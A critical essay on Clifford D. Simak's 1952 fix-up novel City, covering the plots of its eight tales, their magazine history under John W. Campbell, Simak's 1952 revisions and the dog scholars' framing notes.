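# Clifford D. Simak's City: how the book was made, how it works and how it has been judged

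## What City is and what its tales tell

*City* is a science fiction book by the American newspaperman Clifford D. Simak, published in May 1952 by the specialist publisher Gnome Press. Simak assembled it from eight stories he had sold to magazines between 1944 and 1951. They follow a human family, the Websters, and their robot servant, Jenkins, over more than ten thousand years. During that time people abandon their cities and then the Earth, and intelligent dogs take their place. Within the book, the stories are legends that the Dogs tell by the fire about Man, a creature who may never have existed. Each tale opens with a scholarly note, supposedly by dog scholars, that Simak wrote for the 1952 edition. The book won the International Fantasy Award in 1953 and remains Simak's best-known work.

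Simak (1904–1988) grew up in the farming country of Wisconsin and earned his living on newspapers from 1929 until 1976, at the *Minneapolis Star* from 1939. SF Encyclopedia's *Simak, Clifford D* describes his nostalgia for rural Wisconsin as that of an exile, since he spent most of his adult life in a large city almost 200 miles from his birthplace. He wrote fiction on the side, and Sykora (2021) counts twenty-seven novels and more than 120 short stories. His first story appeared in 1931, but he established himself in *Astounding Science Fiction*, edited by John W. Campbell. Rogers (1964), in *A Requiem for Astounding*, recalled that it had been *the* science fiction magazine for thirty years.

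Critics call a book like *City* a fix-up, meaning that the author joins stories that first came out separately, usually revising them and adding linking material. Mark R. Kelly, in Black Gate's *Stories the Dogs Tell*, thinks the book suffers from this origin because each story brings in a new concept, sometimes only to deal with a problem the previous story set up. The complaint is fair, but it is also a useful guide to the plot, since nearly every tale leaves a problem for the next, and the solutions tend to harm humanity more than the problems did.

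The Gnome Press contents list credits seven of the tales to *Astounding* and the last to *Fantastic Adventures*. *City by Clifford D. Simak* (Coats, 2019) gives the time intervals between the later tales.

| Tale | Magazine | Published | Time of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "City" | *Astounding* | May 1944 | 1990 |
| "Huddling Place" | *Astounding* | July 1944 | 2117 |
| "Census" | *Astounding* | September 1944 | about 2183 |
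| "Desertion" | *Astounding* | November 1944 | more than a century after "Census" |
| "Paradise" | *Astounding* | June 1946 | five years after "Desertion" |
| "Hobbies" | *Astounding* | November 1946 | almost two thousand years after "Paradise" |
| "Aesop" | *Astounding* | December 1947 | five thousand years after "Hobbies" |
| "The Simple Way" | *Fantastic Adventures*, as "The Trouble with Ants" | January 1951 | about five thousand years after "Aesop" |

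### The empty city and the house in the country

"City" opens on a suburban lawn, where an old man, Gramp Stevens, grumbles at a robot lawnmower. Almost all his neighbours have gone. Buhlert (2020), in *Retro Review*, explains that they left because family planes and helicopters have made distance unimportant, hydroponics (growing crops without soil) has put farmers out of work and freed their land, and new building methods let people put up big houses on it cheaply. The Simak scholar Robert J. Ewald, quoted in Simak Bibliography's *City*, adds another cause, the threat of atomic war, which has scattered industry. He dates the action to 1992.

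Displaced farmers have moved into the abandoned houses, and the police chief wants to burn the houses to get rid of them. John J. Webster, Gramp's son-in-law and an official of the chamber of commerce, tells the city council that the city is dead. He loses his post for saying so, though Buhlert writes that he is dismissed and Ewald that he resigns. The squatters arm themselves, Gramp takes command of an ornamental cannon, and Webster runs to the mayor's office to prevent a bloodbath, but his speeches fail. Henry Adams, the rich grandson of one of Gramp's old neighbours, ends the quarrel by paying the back taxes on the abandoned houses, which makes him their owner. He plans to have the courts dissolve the city's charter, and to let the squatters stay and restore the place as a museum run by Webster.

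The first tale is close to comedy, and everybody gets what they want. People now live comfortably and far apart, with no practical need of one another, and the next story is about what that does to them.

"Huddling Place" begins with a funeral at which robots carry the coffin. The dead man's son, Jerome Webster, is a surgeon who spent years on Mars and wrote the standard work on Martian medicine. He now stays at home. From his study he can attend a concert, browse a library, or talk with his old friend Juwain, a Martian philosopher, as though they shared a room. When he goes to a spaceport to see off his son Thomas, he panics and barely gets back across the open concrete to the terminal. Jenkins, who enters the book in this tale, tells him that his father had the same fear. To find out whether others share it, Jerome invites some 250 men to visit him. Only three come, so the fear of leaving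 home evidently extends beyond the Websters.

Then word arrives that Juwain needs a brain operation. Only Jerome can perform it, and Juwain cannot travel. Juwain is also close to finishing an idea that would have put mankind ahead a hundred thousand years in two generations, according to "Census" as printed in Astounding (1944). (Ewald's "ten thousand years", in Simak Bibliography's *Huddling Place*, is a slip.) Jerome packs a bag, fights down another attack, and waits for the ship. Jenkins comes in and reports that some men landed and wanted to take Jerome to Mars. He found the idea preposterous and threw them out.

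Buhlert, in a second *Retro Review* (2020), notes that Jenkins, not Jerome, makes the fatal decision to send the ship away. She finds the robot almost sinister on rereading and wonders whether he is slyly making Jerome more dependent on him. Coats gives a plainer account, in which Jenkins believes that his owner would never leave the house. This fits better, because Jenkins has seen the father's illness and has just seen the son's, and on that evidence sending the ship away is a sensible thing for a good servant to do. But he has come to know his master's habits so well that he no longer asks him what he wants.

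John Clute reads "huddling place" as Simak's mocking name for the great cities, in a comment on Unglue.it's *City*. By the end of this tale, the phrase fits the country house at least as well.

### Dogs, ants and a man who does not care

"Census" takes place sixty-six years after Jerome's failure, according to Simak Bibliography's *Census*. Richard Grant, a government census taker, is resting by a spring when a small black dog chases a squirrel past him, stops, and says hello. The dog, Nathaniel, lives with the Websters. Jerome's son Thomas is now an old man. His starship is on its way to Alpha Centauri with one of his sons aboard, and another son, Bruce, has taught dogs to talk.

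Summaries differ on how the dogs gained speech. Coats says Bruce Webster used genetic engineering. In the magazine text of "Census", he uses surgery and grafting, because a dog's tongue and throat are not made for speech, and he is experimenting with lenses so that dogs can read. When Grant asks whether the dogs pass the changes on to their pups, Webster says he hopes so, but that it is too soon to tell and he may know in another twenty years. The later tales depict a civilization of speaking dogs, which requires that the changes became hereditary.

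Bruce's reasons go back to Juwain, the Martian who would have given mankind a new viewpoint if a Webster had not let him die. Bruce wants to supply one by other means. Two intelligent species that think differently could check each other's thoughts, and each could reach ideas the other would miss. So he tells Nathaniel to think dog thoughts and leave human thoughts alone. Nathaniel is proud of his dog thoughts. In what sounds like a puppy's boast, he tells Grant that dogs see and hear things in the night that would leave people too scared to move. The claim turns out to be true several thousand years later.

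Grant's real errand also concerns Juwain. The World Committee, Earth's government, has sent him to look for mutants, people of abnormal intellect who live outside society among the descendants of the ruined farmers. He carries Juwain's unfinished notes and hopes a mind free of ordinary human habits of thought can complete them. Joe, who is 163 years old and calls himself scarcely adolescent, has such a mind and can hear other people think. He has been mending a local family's farm machinery for generations without waiting for thanks, and twenty years earlier he glanced over Thomas Webster's shoulder and pointed out the error in the starship's drive.

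Joe has also changed the ants. He reasoned that they had stopped advancing because they spent all their effort finding food and because hibernation wiped out whatever they had learned, so they started from nothing each spring. He fed one colony, put a glass house over the hill and heated it through the winter. He left out a couple of tiny carts, and the ants took ten years to work out what they were for. They took up smelting, with a row of smoking chimneys, without his help. Grant looks for a motive in scientific curiosity or compassion, but Joe did it to amuse himself, and he has not looked at the ants for almost fifteen years.

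Joe reads the notes, points to the place where Juwain went wrong, and pockets them. He refuses to finish the work for "you squalling humans". Then he kicks the anthill over, and when Grant goes for his gun, Joe knocks him out.

While Joe reads, Grant realizes that he was wrong to assume a free enough mind would want to help. Joe lacks the need for other people's approval, the pressure that has held human beings together as hunger held the ants to their routine. Grant admits that this need has led to mobs and massacres, but he sees no society without it. Here Simak gives the first three tales a common argument. The scattered families of "City" and "Huddling Place" have been living with less and less of that pressure. Joe feels none at all, and Grant fears that everyone may end up like Joe.

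He tells Nathaniel, one of the dogs, that if men change, the dogs must carry on the dream, and "you'll have to pretend that you are men". That contradicts what Bruce Webster has been teaching, and the later tales support Bruce, since the Dogs build something of their own.

Jenkins, the butler, is in the house throughout. He has served the family for four generations, and he waters old Thomas's whiskey on the doctor's orders without consulting Thomas. The Websters and Grant talk repeatedly about Jerome, who could not go to Mars and so let a friend die. None of them mentions that Jerome had packed and that Jenkins sent the ship away, so the family has spent two generations atoning for a decision Jenkins made. Modern summaries often leave this out too; Kelly's in Black Gate describes Jerome as simply unable to go.

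### Jupiter

"Desertion" moves from the Websters to a domed station on Jupiter, where Kent Fowler is in charge of a machine that converts men into lopers, the toughest of the planet's native creatures. Humans intend to take over Jupiter as they have the smaller planets, but they cannot survive on its surface in their own bodies. Five men have gone out as lopers, and nobody knows why none has come back. Fowler goes next, with his old dog, Towser.

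Fowler expects ammonia rain, fumes and deafening storms, but with a loper's senses he finds a drifting purple mist and lightning that is a pleasure to watch. He and Towser can talk to each other in thought, and both begin to understand things that were beyond their old brains. Fowler wonders whether the minds of Earth creatures are naturally slow and foggy. Kelly, in Black Gate, objects that this resembles the debunked claim that people use only a tenth of their brains, though he thinks Simak is right that human senses take in very little of what there is. Fowler's experience solves the mystery of the five men, who were not dead. He and Towser refuse to change back into man and dog.

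In "Paradise" Fowler does go back, after five years, because he thinks the rest of humanity ought to know. His news reaches another Webster, Tyler, who holds high office on Earth and sees at once where it will lead. Fletcher Vredenburgh describes the dilemma in Black Gate's *A World Gone to the Dogs*. Humanity has achieved lasting peace and cultural growth, and Fowler's report will tempt most people to give them up. Only killing Fowler would be sure to silence him, and no one has committed a murder in the Solar System for more than a century. Tyler cannot do it, though the murder would have kept the human race on Earth, because it would also have destroyed the best thing people had achieved there.

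Fowler still cannot convey what a loper feels, because no words can describe it. Joe solves this problem with the Juwain philosophy, which he and the other mutants have completed and which lets one mind fully grasp another's point of view. The mutants are telepaths and have no use for it themselves, so Joe spreads it to the public through a trick kaleidoscope that alters the mind of whoever looks into it. After that, everyone who listens to Fowler knows exactly what he means, and most of humanity leaves for Jupiter.

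The plot returns here to the philosophy lost in "Huddling Place", which three generations of Websters mourned as the thing that would have saved mankind. When it finally arrives, it does just what Juwain's admirers had promised, and it empties the Earth. Vredenburgh's Black Gate essay adds that Simak never shows the public's first response to Fowler's message; readers learn what people chose when the next story opens and they are gone.

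### Geneva and the peace of the animals

In "Hobbies", about five thousand humans remain, all in Geneva. They have everything they need and nothing to do, so they paint, invent elaborate cocktails, or lie in tanks and have dreams of their choice. Jon Webster's hobby is writing a book. He visits the old family house and finds the Dogs there, with robots serving as their hands, working on projects no human had thought of. They are trying to civilize the wolves and bring all animals into one brotherhood. They have also learned to sense cobblies, beings from worlds that lie alongside this one, which must be what Nathaniel's ancestors howled at. Webster decides that the Dogs are groping after truth "in a direction that man passed by without a second glance".

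Webster concludes that the dogs will do better without people, even friendly ones. He goes back to Geneva, seals the city off with its five thousand people inside, without their consent, and puts himself into suspended animation. None of them has harmed a dog, but Webster acts on what he knows of human beings in general.

By the time of "Aesop" the Dogs have nearly forgotten Man. A few humans who were outside Geneva have left descendants, and the animals call them websters, using the family name as the word for the species. Most animals can talk. The Canons, the Dogs' law, forbid any killing, and former predators eat at feeding stations. This is a change from the day Nathaniel met Grant, when his first suggestion was that they shoot the squirrel. Since nothing eats anything else, the Earth is filling up, and the Dogs have begun to look to the parallel worlds for room.

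Then killing returns, which Coats attributes both to a cobbly that has crossed over and to the websters. Jenkins, now seven thousand years old and guardian of the Dogs, has a new body with a telepathic sense. Before the cobbly flees, he reads in its mind how to move between worlds. He uses this knowledge to take the websters away from the Earth for good, and he goes with them.

SF Encyclopedia calls Jenkins an excellently depicted robot but complains that in the early tales he behaves uncomfortably like Stepin Fetchit, the Black film comedian of the 1930s known for servile roles. The complaint is fair, and Simak changes Jenkins a great deal in the later tales. In "Huddling Place" he is a butler who turns a ship's crew off the lawn, deciding for one man out of deference and without knowing what is at stake. By "Aesop" he is knowingly deciding for all the free human beings left on the planet.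 He still looks after them, but when their interests conflict with those of the Dogs, he puts the Dogs first.

Critics differ on how harsh this is. Vredenburgh calls Simak's treatment of humanity's downfall remorseless. Ewald, in remarks on the whole book that Simak Bibliography's *City* reproduces, thinks Simak merely sends the species to a new frontier, where human ambition and cussedness might start over. Ewald's reading is hard to reconcile with Jenkins's reasons for moving the websters. Jenkins no longer believes they can live beside other creatures without killing them, and moving them to a new world doesn't change that.

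In the eighth tale, "The Simple Way", he returns alone after five thousand years and finds the descendants of Joe's ants covering the Earth with a single building.

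## How the stories were written and made into a book, 1943–1952

As far as anyone has established, the story Simak wrote first was "Desertion", the fourth of the eight in the book, in which men changed into lopers refuse to come back from Jupiter. He sent it to Campbell in July 1943, and Campbell printed it in November 1944, after running "City", "Huddling Place" and "Census". The evidence comes from Simak's private journals, which David W. Wixon, his close friend and literary executor, used for his introduction to a 2015 edition of *City*. *Post-dog tales about human extinction* (Sýkora, 2021) reports Wixon's findings.

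In the book's order, the stories form a chain of causes. Cheap flight empties the cities, people who live alone grow afraid to go out, and their descendants leave the Earth altogether. Simak started near the end of that chain with "Desertion", in which a man named Fowler and his dog no longer want to be a man and a dog, and only afterwards worked out what sort of world they came from. Nothing in "Desertion" connects it with the Websters. Wixon remarks that the story gives no hint of belonging to a series, and Alva Rogers, in his history of the magazine, discusses the other three tales of 1944 without mentioning it. Simak did not tie it in until "Paradise", nineteen months later, in which Fowler returns home and faces a Webster.

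### Held or refused

Sýkora and Wixon describe the sixteen months that "Desertion" waited differently. Sýkora writes that Campbell at first refused to publish the story, but the word he quotes from Wixon is "held", for later publication. A refused story goes back to the author, who can sell it elsewhere, whereas an editor who holds a story means to print it. Nothing that Sýkora quotes from Wixon shows that Campbell returned the manuscript, so "held" is the safer word.

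Campbell sometimes bought a story without knowing when he would run it. SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v34n03, November 1944* gives an example from the same issue as "Desertion". Theodore Sturgeon wrote his novella "Killdozer!" in May 1944. Campbell paid his highest rate for it and told Sturgeon that he had no idea how or when he could fit it in, but then rearranged his schedule and had it in print by November. So a delay doesn't prove that Campbell disliked a story. But in 1944 he ran three newer Simak stories before "Desertion", which makes it hard to believe that he delayed it only because his schedule was full.

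Wixon calls the delay a mystery. He sees no reason for it unless someone had recognized before publication that "Desertion" set up "Paradise", and he wonders whether Simak or Campbell already had a whole book in mind. The dates don't fit this well, because Campbell printed "Desertion" long before "Paradise" appeared. If he was waiting for anything, it was more likely the three tales set earlier in the history. Sýkora says Simak "needed" to write those first, though he cites no letter in which Campbell asked for them.

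Sýkora's own explanation is that the story offended Campbell. Its characters give up being human and are glad of it, and Sýkora argues that Campbell held conservative views about humanity's special place. He offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, and suggests that Simak's journals and the two men's letters might settle it.

Other stories that Campbell published count against the hypothesis. In May 1944 he printed Chester S. Geier's "Environment", in which two men explore an empty alien city that slowly changes them into flying crystal creatures. SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v33n03, May 1944* lists it among the stories in which the aliens win, and calls the idea that Campbell always insisted on human supremacy a "big myth". In 1946 Campbell published "Paradise", in which most of humanity does what Fowler and Towser had done. An editor repelled by their story is unlikely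 to have accepted one that applies the same idea to humanity at large.

Sýkora thinks "Aesop" may have been a compromise, since it sends the last free humans to another world, where they can start their history again, and there might be any number of such worlds. But "Aesop" came out eighteen months after "Paradise", so this explanation can't very well account for why Campbell had accepted the earlier story.

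### How the series caught on

Simak had drifted away from science fiction in the mid-1930s and came back when Campbell took over the magazine in 1937. Robert Silverberg's 1995 *Introduction to Clifford Simak's City* places him in the second rank of the magazine's contributors over the next few years, with competent stories that appeared every four to seven months. He was not one of Campbell's stars in 1944, when the first four tales of *City* came out two months apart.

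Their reception can be followed, roughly, in the Analytical Laboratory, the department in which Campbell reported how readers had ranked the stories in an earlier issue. Each story's score was the average place that readers gave it, so a low number was good. The results for May 1944 were:

| Place | Score | Story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | Chester S. Geier's "Environment" |
| 2 | 2.5 | E. Mayne Hull's serial *The Winged Man* |
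| 3 | 3.0 | George O. Smith's "Latent Image", published under a pen name |
| 4 | 3.3 | Simak's "City" |
| 5 | 3.7 | Fredric Brown's "The Yehudi Principle" |

The story placed fourth among the issue's eight pieces of fiction, which was respectable but gave no hint that a famous book was under way. Silverberg blames the folksy opening, with Gramp Stevens in his lawn chair, because it suggested only amiable country humour.

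The next two stories, "Huddling Place" and "Census", did better. According to Silverberg, both finished second, each behind an instalment of *Renaissance*, a popular serial by Raymond F. Jones. He takes this as a sign that readers quickly saw that Simak was doing something special. "Aesop" came first in December 1947, ahead of an instalment of *Children of the Lens*, the long-awaited novel by E. E. Smith.

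The polls were less reliable than their decimal scores make them look. Campbell left the Analytical Laboratory out of the May 1944 issue because he was short of space and letters, and SF Magazines notes that he then changed its schedule to give readers longer to write in. A story's place also depended on what else was in the issue. Even so, Simak's two second places are more impressive than they look, because only a serial beat him each time, so his was the best-liked complete story in both issues. By the end of 1947, he had even beaten a famous serial.

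Campbell evidently noticed, and he made "Census" the cover story for September 1944. According to the Gnome Press bibliography, the first robot he allowed on the magazine's cover came from a *City* story, although Isaac Asimov had been writing about robots for him for years.

### Why the ants went elsewhere

The series seemed to end with "Aesop." Then, in January 1951, "The Trouble with Ants" appeared in *Fantastic Adventures*, which Howard Browne edited and Silverberg calls a mediocre magazine. This caused a good deal of talk. The first seven stories had appeared in *Astounding*, so everybody assumed that Campbell had turned down the eighth.

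Simak later recalled that Campbell had written to him that "we had enough of the series". Simak took him at his word and said that he never argued with an editor.

Silverberg reports that fellow writers suspected Campbell would not publish a story with so little hope for the Earth's human inhabitants, and he thinks the idea of meekly handing the planet to ants would never have appealed to Campbell. He also suggests that Campbell may have found the story too inconclusive to end a famous series. Sýkora takes up the first explanation and connects it to his theory about "Desertion". Ewald's book, as quoted by Simak Bibliography, states as fact that Simak was "forced to sell" the story elsewhere because Campbell did not like ants inheriting the Earth, but the quoted passage gives no evidence for this.

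Some things do support the suspicion. Editors often give authors a polite reason in place of the real one, and Simak was trusting. When the teenage Asimov criticized one of his stories in a letter to the magazine, Simak wrote to ask him what was wrong with it so that he could improve. Judging by the poll for "Aesop", readers had not tired of the series either. And in 1952, close to the time of the rejection, Campbell described science fiction as a literature that assumes there are "goals ahead larger than those we know", a description that "The Trouble with Ants" fits poorly.

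Campbell did, however, print other bleak stories, including "Environment", most of *City*, and Lester del Rey's "Though Dreamers Die", in which man's dream survives only through his robots (listed in SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v32n06, February 1944*). From *City* he published the emptying of the Earth, the sealing of Geneva and the removal of the last free humans. By the time he saw the story about the ants, the series had left scarcely any people on the planet. The Dogs and del Rey's robots are heirs whom humans made and taught, whereas the ants owe people only a push from Joe and care nothing for them. Perhaps that difference mattered to Campbell, but nobody has documented such an objection, which would be narrower than a general dislike of pessimism.

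The stories by Geier and del Rey date from 1944, and Campbell's taste may have changed by 1950, which weakens the comparison. But Simak's is the only account from someone who read the letter, and it is believable. "Aesop" reads like an ending and was published more than three years before "The Trouble with Ants", so an editor might well have thought the series finished. Unless a letter turns up that contradicts it, Simak's version should stand, with the ants as a possible extra reason.

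### Simak's motive and the dates

Many years later, in a statement that Silverberg quotes, Simak said that he wrote the series in "a revulsion against mass killing and as a protest against war". He also called it a kind of wish fulfilment, the creation of a world he thought there ought to be, full of gentleness, kindness and courage. He said the series was nostalgic because he was nostalgic himself. He had made the dogs and robots the kind of people he would like to live with, and said they had to be dogs and robots because "people were not that kind of folks".

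Silverberg does not say where or when Simak made this statement. Simak wrote a foreword for the 1976 Ace Books paperback, and Author Wars lists the foreword as new to that edition, but Silverberg does not say the statement comes from it. The statement is a recollection, so it needs checking against the dates.

The dates partly fit Simak's revulsion at mass killing, since he sent off "Desertion" in the middle of the Second World War. But that story is about the limits of human senses and doesn't deal with war. "Huddling Place" is about fear of the open, and "Census" contains at most a passing protest, when Grant reflects on mobs and massacres. "City" comes closer, since it ends with an armed quarrel that nobody has to fight. Killing becomes the central subject only in the stories published after the war. In "Paradise" Tyler Webster refuses to commit one murder to save the human race, and in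 "Aesop" the animals' whole order rests on a ban on killing. The gentle dogs and robots Simak described also appear mostly in these later stories.

So the statement fits the finished series better than its beginning. A writer looking back on a finished book can easily believe he knew from the start what it was about. Simak may also have been thinking of the book's text, for which he had added the war to the first tale.

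### What Simak added to "City"

The review site Science Fiction Ruminations compared the 1944 text of "City" with the version in the 1952 book and found that Simak had added about a page. Most of the new material concerns atomic war, and the rest smooths the narrative, for instance near the end. The site checked "Huddling Place" more quickly and saw no large additions.

In the magazine version, people leave the cities because leaving has become cheap and pleasant. Atomic energy is already in the story, but as a matter of economic policy. When John Webster goes to the Bureau of Human Adjustment to look for work, Simak explains that the arrival of atomics forced the World Committee to choose between introducing new inventions gradually, so that people had time to adapt, and developing them as fast as possible. The committee chose speed, and the farmers squatting in the empty houses are among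 the people who could not keep up. If anyone is to blame for the death of the city in the 1944 version, it is the government, for moving too fast.

For the book, Simak gave Gramp Stevens and young Henry Adams a new conversation. Adams says that his grandfather went into atomic power as soon as it was released to industry, right after "the Moscow agreement". Gramp says that was right after they decided they couldn't fight a war. He adds that it is hard to fight a war when there is nothing to aim at, and Adams takes him to mean the cities. Gramp finds it funny that people couldn't be scared out of town by waving any number of atom bombs at them, but scattered like rabbits when they were given cheap land and family planes.

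The other large addition, nearly a page long, is in Webster's speech to the city council. He tells the councillors that the world's cities would have been destroyed in an atomic war if people had not deserted them. He asks whether they have forgotten the 1950s and 1960s, when people woke at night and listened for the bomb. (Most of that period was still in the future for the book's first readers.) But people left, he says, industry dispersed, and "there were no targets and there was no war".

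Science Fiction Ruminations describes the threat of nuclear war as an additional reason for the flight to the country, and Ewald's summary of the tale treats it in much the same way. Gramp contradicts both when he says that the bomb failed to move people and that cheap land and planes succeeded, which is the explanation Simak had given in 1944. Webster leaves open whether industry moved out deliberately, for safety, but ordinary families left for the reasons Gramp gives, and the emptying of the cities prevented the war.

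This changes the whole history, even though its first cause stays the same. In the magazine version, people drift apart for the sake of comfort, and a reader can easily imagine them staying together and being better off. Jerome Webster's terror of open spaces, Juwain's death and its consequences then look like the results of an avoidable mistake. In the book, staying together would have destroyed them. The later Websters are lonely because of the move that got people through the twentieth century alive, and the World Committee's haste, which had looked merely callous, helped to save everybody. The first tale now also matches "Paradise", where another Webster has to weigh peace against the survival of human society. John Webster's generation gets both by giving up the city, but Tyler Webster has to choose between them.

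Simak returned to the abandonment of the cities in "Full Cycle" (1955), which Science Fiction Ruminations calls a conceptual rewrite of "City". In the later story, nuclear terror is the main reason people leave.

### The Gnome Press edition

When the *City* stories first came out, paperbacks were new and only a few small private presses published science fiction in hardcover. Most magazine stories, Silverberg recalls, survived only in collectors' files of old pulps. By the early 1950s those presses were reprinting the best-known series from *Astounding*, among them Asimov's *Foundation* stories and Smith's *Lensman* novels, and *City* followed in 1952.

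The Gnome Press bibliography records a first printing of 5,000 copies, with 224 pages and green boards, priced at $2.75. The copyright registration is dated 15 May, and *Kirkus Reviews* gave 28 May as the expected publication date. "The Trouble with Ants" appeared in the book as "The Simple Way". Novels sold better than collections, so the front of the jacket called the book "A New Science Fiction Novel", although its oldest parts had been in print for eight years. Simak wrote a preface and notes for the book in the voice of dog scholars, which made the claim easier to believe. The bibliography calls the label utterly false but adds that such dealings were normal at the time.

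On 27 June 1952, eight years after the story with Gramp's lawnmower appeared, Simak's own newspaper reported that a machine just like it had been front-page news the week before. Simak was a little embarrassed, because he felt science fiction writers ought to be more than eight years ahead.

Gnome was careless about details. It misspelled the name of the jacket artist, Frank Kelly Freas, and did so four more times over the following year. The copyright page of *City* lists only seven of the earlier stories on which the book is based. It omits "Desertion", which Simak had sent to Campbell in July 1943.

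## The dog scholars' commentary and the two endings

The copyright page of the 1952 Gnome edition lists seven earlier stories, but the editor who introduces the book, a Dog whom Simak invented for that edition, counts eight. In the preface, as translated in the Spanish edition *Ciudad* (2011), families of Dogs gather at the hearth on nights when the north wind blows. After each tale the pups ask what a man is, or a city, or a war. Storytellers often reply that it is only a story and that no such things exist. The editor thinks this answer may satisfy pups but explains nothing, so he precedes each tale with a note of one to four pages on how scholars have interpreted it.

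The editor promises to stay out of the quarrels about Man but then takes a side, saying that without evidence the sensible view is that Man never existed. On this view, the early Dogs imagined him as a tribal god they could call on in trouble. The editor also reports two minority views. Some Dogs believe Man was a real visitor from another land or dimension, who helped them for a time and went home. Others believe that men and dogs came up together, built a shared culture and parted too long ago for anyone to trace. The second view is very nearly right. The first is right only about the departure, since the last free websters did leave for another dimension, though they had not come from one.

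The notes name three scholars. Bounce has spent a lifetime on the tales and thinks their account of how cities arose is a clever attempt to support an impossible idea. Rover considers the first tale almost pure myth, full of symbols nobody can interpret any more, and has wondered whether it began as satire. Tige is nearly alone in believing the tales record real events, and the blogger Johnny Pez points out that Tige also thinks humans wrote the earliest of them. In *Gone to the Dogs* (2019), the reviewer Alan Brown says the three scholars remind him of biblical historians trying to separate fact from parable.

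The editor has to define killing for Dogs, as a usually violent process in which one living thing destroys another, and adds that war seems to have been killing on an inconceivable scale. Rover makes a good argument that no Dog could have thought of killing or war, so the tales must date from a savage age that left no records. His conclusion is true, but it supports Tige's view of the tales better than his own.

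### What the reader knows

The Dogs dispute whether humans ever existed, and most of the jokes depend on the reader being human. Their economists and sociologists hold that a city is impossible. They say any creature with nerves fine enough to build a civilization would go mad in so small a space, and the general neurosis would soon destroy the civilization. Sýkora attributes a similar belief to Simak, that human nature stayed rural and never adapted to cities. But the second tale counts against the Dogs' theory, because Jerome Webster develops his neurosis in a country house, more than a century after people left the cities.

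The scholars are just as confident that Dogs invented robots. They assume this because robots serve them so well as hands, but the reader has seen the robot Jenkins waiting on Jerome Webster before any dog could speak. Kelly, in Black Gate, compares this with the creationist assumption that the universe exists for humanity's sake. He also notes that the Dogs dismiss travel to other planets as fantasy because they believe the stars are lights hanging in the sky. They therefore can't accept "Desertion" and "Paradise" as history, though these tales explain where nearly all the people went.

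Jon Webster meant the Dogs to lose this knowledge. Before he went into suspended animation in Geneva, he urged Jenkins to let them forget Man, and by the time of "Aesop" they nearly have. When the scholars weigh the evidence and decide that Man is a myth, they reach the conclusion Webster wanted.

In the best of the jokes, dogs have recently found fragments of a long literary work, which some scholars take as proof that Man wrote part of the legend. The editor is unimpressed, but admits it is significant, or disturbing, that the fragments seem to share a title with one of the eight tales and that the title is a meaningless word. Brown identifies the tale as "Aesop", so the fragments presumably come from a copy of Aesop's fables, in which human storytellers used talking animals to teach people how to behave. The joke is that the dogs, who are talking animals themselves, think humans are the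 ones who were made up.

The editor suggests that the first tale is difficult because it doesn't even mention a dog, although Gramp Stevens, standing in the empty street with his eyes shut, remembers a neighbour's dog barking. Simak may have forgotten the line, which he had written eight years earlier, or he may have had the canine editor miss it as a joke. The same note treats "women" and "wives" as synonyms, a reasonable mistake for a Dog with only these tales to go on. A reader commenting on Brown's article can't tell whether Simak meant this seriously, and complains that the Webster women are never heard from.

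In the preface, the editor is most troubled by the tales' reverence for Man. The editor feels that it goes deeper than the worship of a tribal god and must have its roots in some forgotten belief or rite. It resembles a pet dog's devotion to its owner. Simak dedicated the book to the memory of Scootie, his Scottish terrier, "who was Nathaniel".

### Missing pieces

The stories have gaps between them because Simak wrote them one at a time for magazines. The notes give another reason. As Sýkora observes, they turn independent stories into fragments of a single legend. The clearest case is Tige's theory about the first tale. Tige argues that people who had lived through the fall of a mighty mechanical civilization would never have described it so briefly, and that the tale must therefore be a scrap of an epic at least as long as the whole legend, perhaps one of the less important scraps.

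"City" is short because Simak wrote it for one issue of *Astounding* and it deals with a local quarrel over empty houses. But after reading Tige's theory, a reader can easily imagine the rest of the epic and think of the parts Simak never wrote as lost.

The later breaks benefit in the same way. Nearly the whole human race leaves for Jupiter between "Paradise" and "Hobbies". Readers would expect a novelist to explain that gap, but a legend passed on by word of mouth might well have lost the episode. "Desertion" has no Webster in it. Its note calls it probably the most rewarding of the eight stories, though short, and recommends it for "thoughtful, careful reading". Sýkora takes this as a hint from Simak that the story is the key to the book. The note also makes the awkward transition less noticeable, since readers told to study a puzzling text are less likely to ask why it has nothing to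 do with the story before it.

Reviewing the book in *Astounding* in January 1953, P. Schuyler Miller placed it among the best science fiction of 1952 but thought the new linking material inferior to the original stories. Many of the magazine's readers had known those stories for years, so the notes were most of what was new to them. The notes are slight compared with "Desertion". They have no plot, and repetition does not make the joke of a learned authority called Rover any funnier.

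Later readers, who read the stories and notes together, have liked the frame more. Brown, who has read a lot of fix-ups, calls this frame "far and away my favorite". Kelly complains about the joins between the stories but finds the notes the most striking thing in the book. He values them because they make humanity's privileged position look like the result of circumstances that will change.

Kelly and Brown have the better case. Miller compared the notes with the stories, but the notes matter mainly because they change how the stories read. In the magazine, "City" opened as a mild comedy about an old man and a lawnmower. In the book, readers reach the same scene just after learning that the Dogs of the future doubt humans ever existed. The frame can't give the eight stories a single plot, but it gives readers a reason to care about their small details.

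### "The Simple Way"

The scholars doubt that the eighth tale is authentic because, according to Brown, it feels different from the others and describes a world that dogs share with ants. They evidently know of no such ants, which suggests that they don't live on the Earth of the tales. By the end of the eighth tale, the Dogs have moved to parallel worlds. If the scholars are descended from those emigrants, they lack evidence for cities because any ruins are on the planet their ancestors left.

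When the tale begins, peace among the animals has left the Earth full. Even the meat-eaters now live on substitutes grown in vats, and a lottery decides who will leave to settle other worlds, as Vredenburgh explains in Black Gate. Robots have begun to desert their owners. A raccoon named Archie loses his robot, Rufus, who announces that he must go and help the ants. Archie suspects a flea that ticks like a machine, and he is close to the truth. The ants make robots of their own size, which bore into the skulls of the full-sized robots and put them to work on an enormous building. Ewald, in Simak Bibliography's *The Simple Way*, says it covers a township, usually a square six miles on a side in the Midwest. It keeps growing, and nobody can communicate with the ants to ask what it is for.

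Homer, the leader of the Dogs, consults the wild robots, who live on their own in the countryside. One of them, Andrew, is old enough to remember how Joe helped the ants and then kicked over their hill. Homer also asks Jenkins, who has just come home from the world where he took the last free websters. The websters there have died out, which largely contradicts Ewald's idea that human ambition might begin again on a new frontier.

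Jenkins doesn't know what to do about ants, but he remembers that people did. He goes to Geneva and wakes Jon Webster, who readily tells him the simple way of the title, which is to poison them with a bait that works slowly enough for the ants to carry it home. Jenkins thanks him, lets him go back to sleep, and tells the Dogs that the websters had no answer, so the Dogs abandon the Earth. The ants get only the planet, and the preface has already shown Dogs alive and arguing long afterwards, although Kirkus Reviews (1952) took the ending to mean that the ants would eventually annihilate the Dogs.

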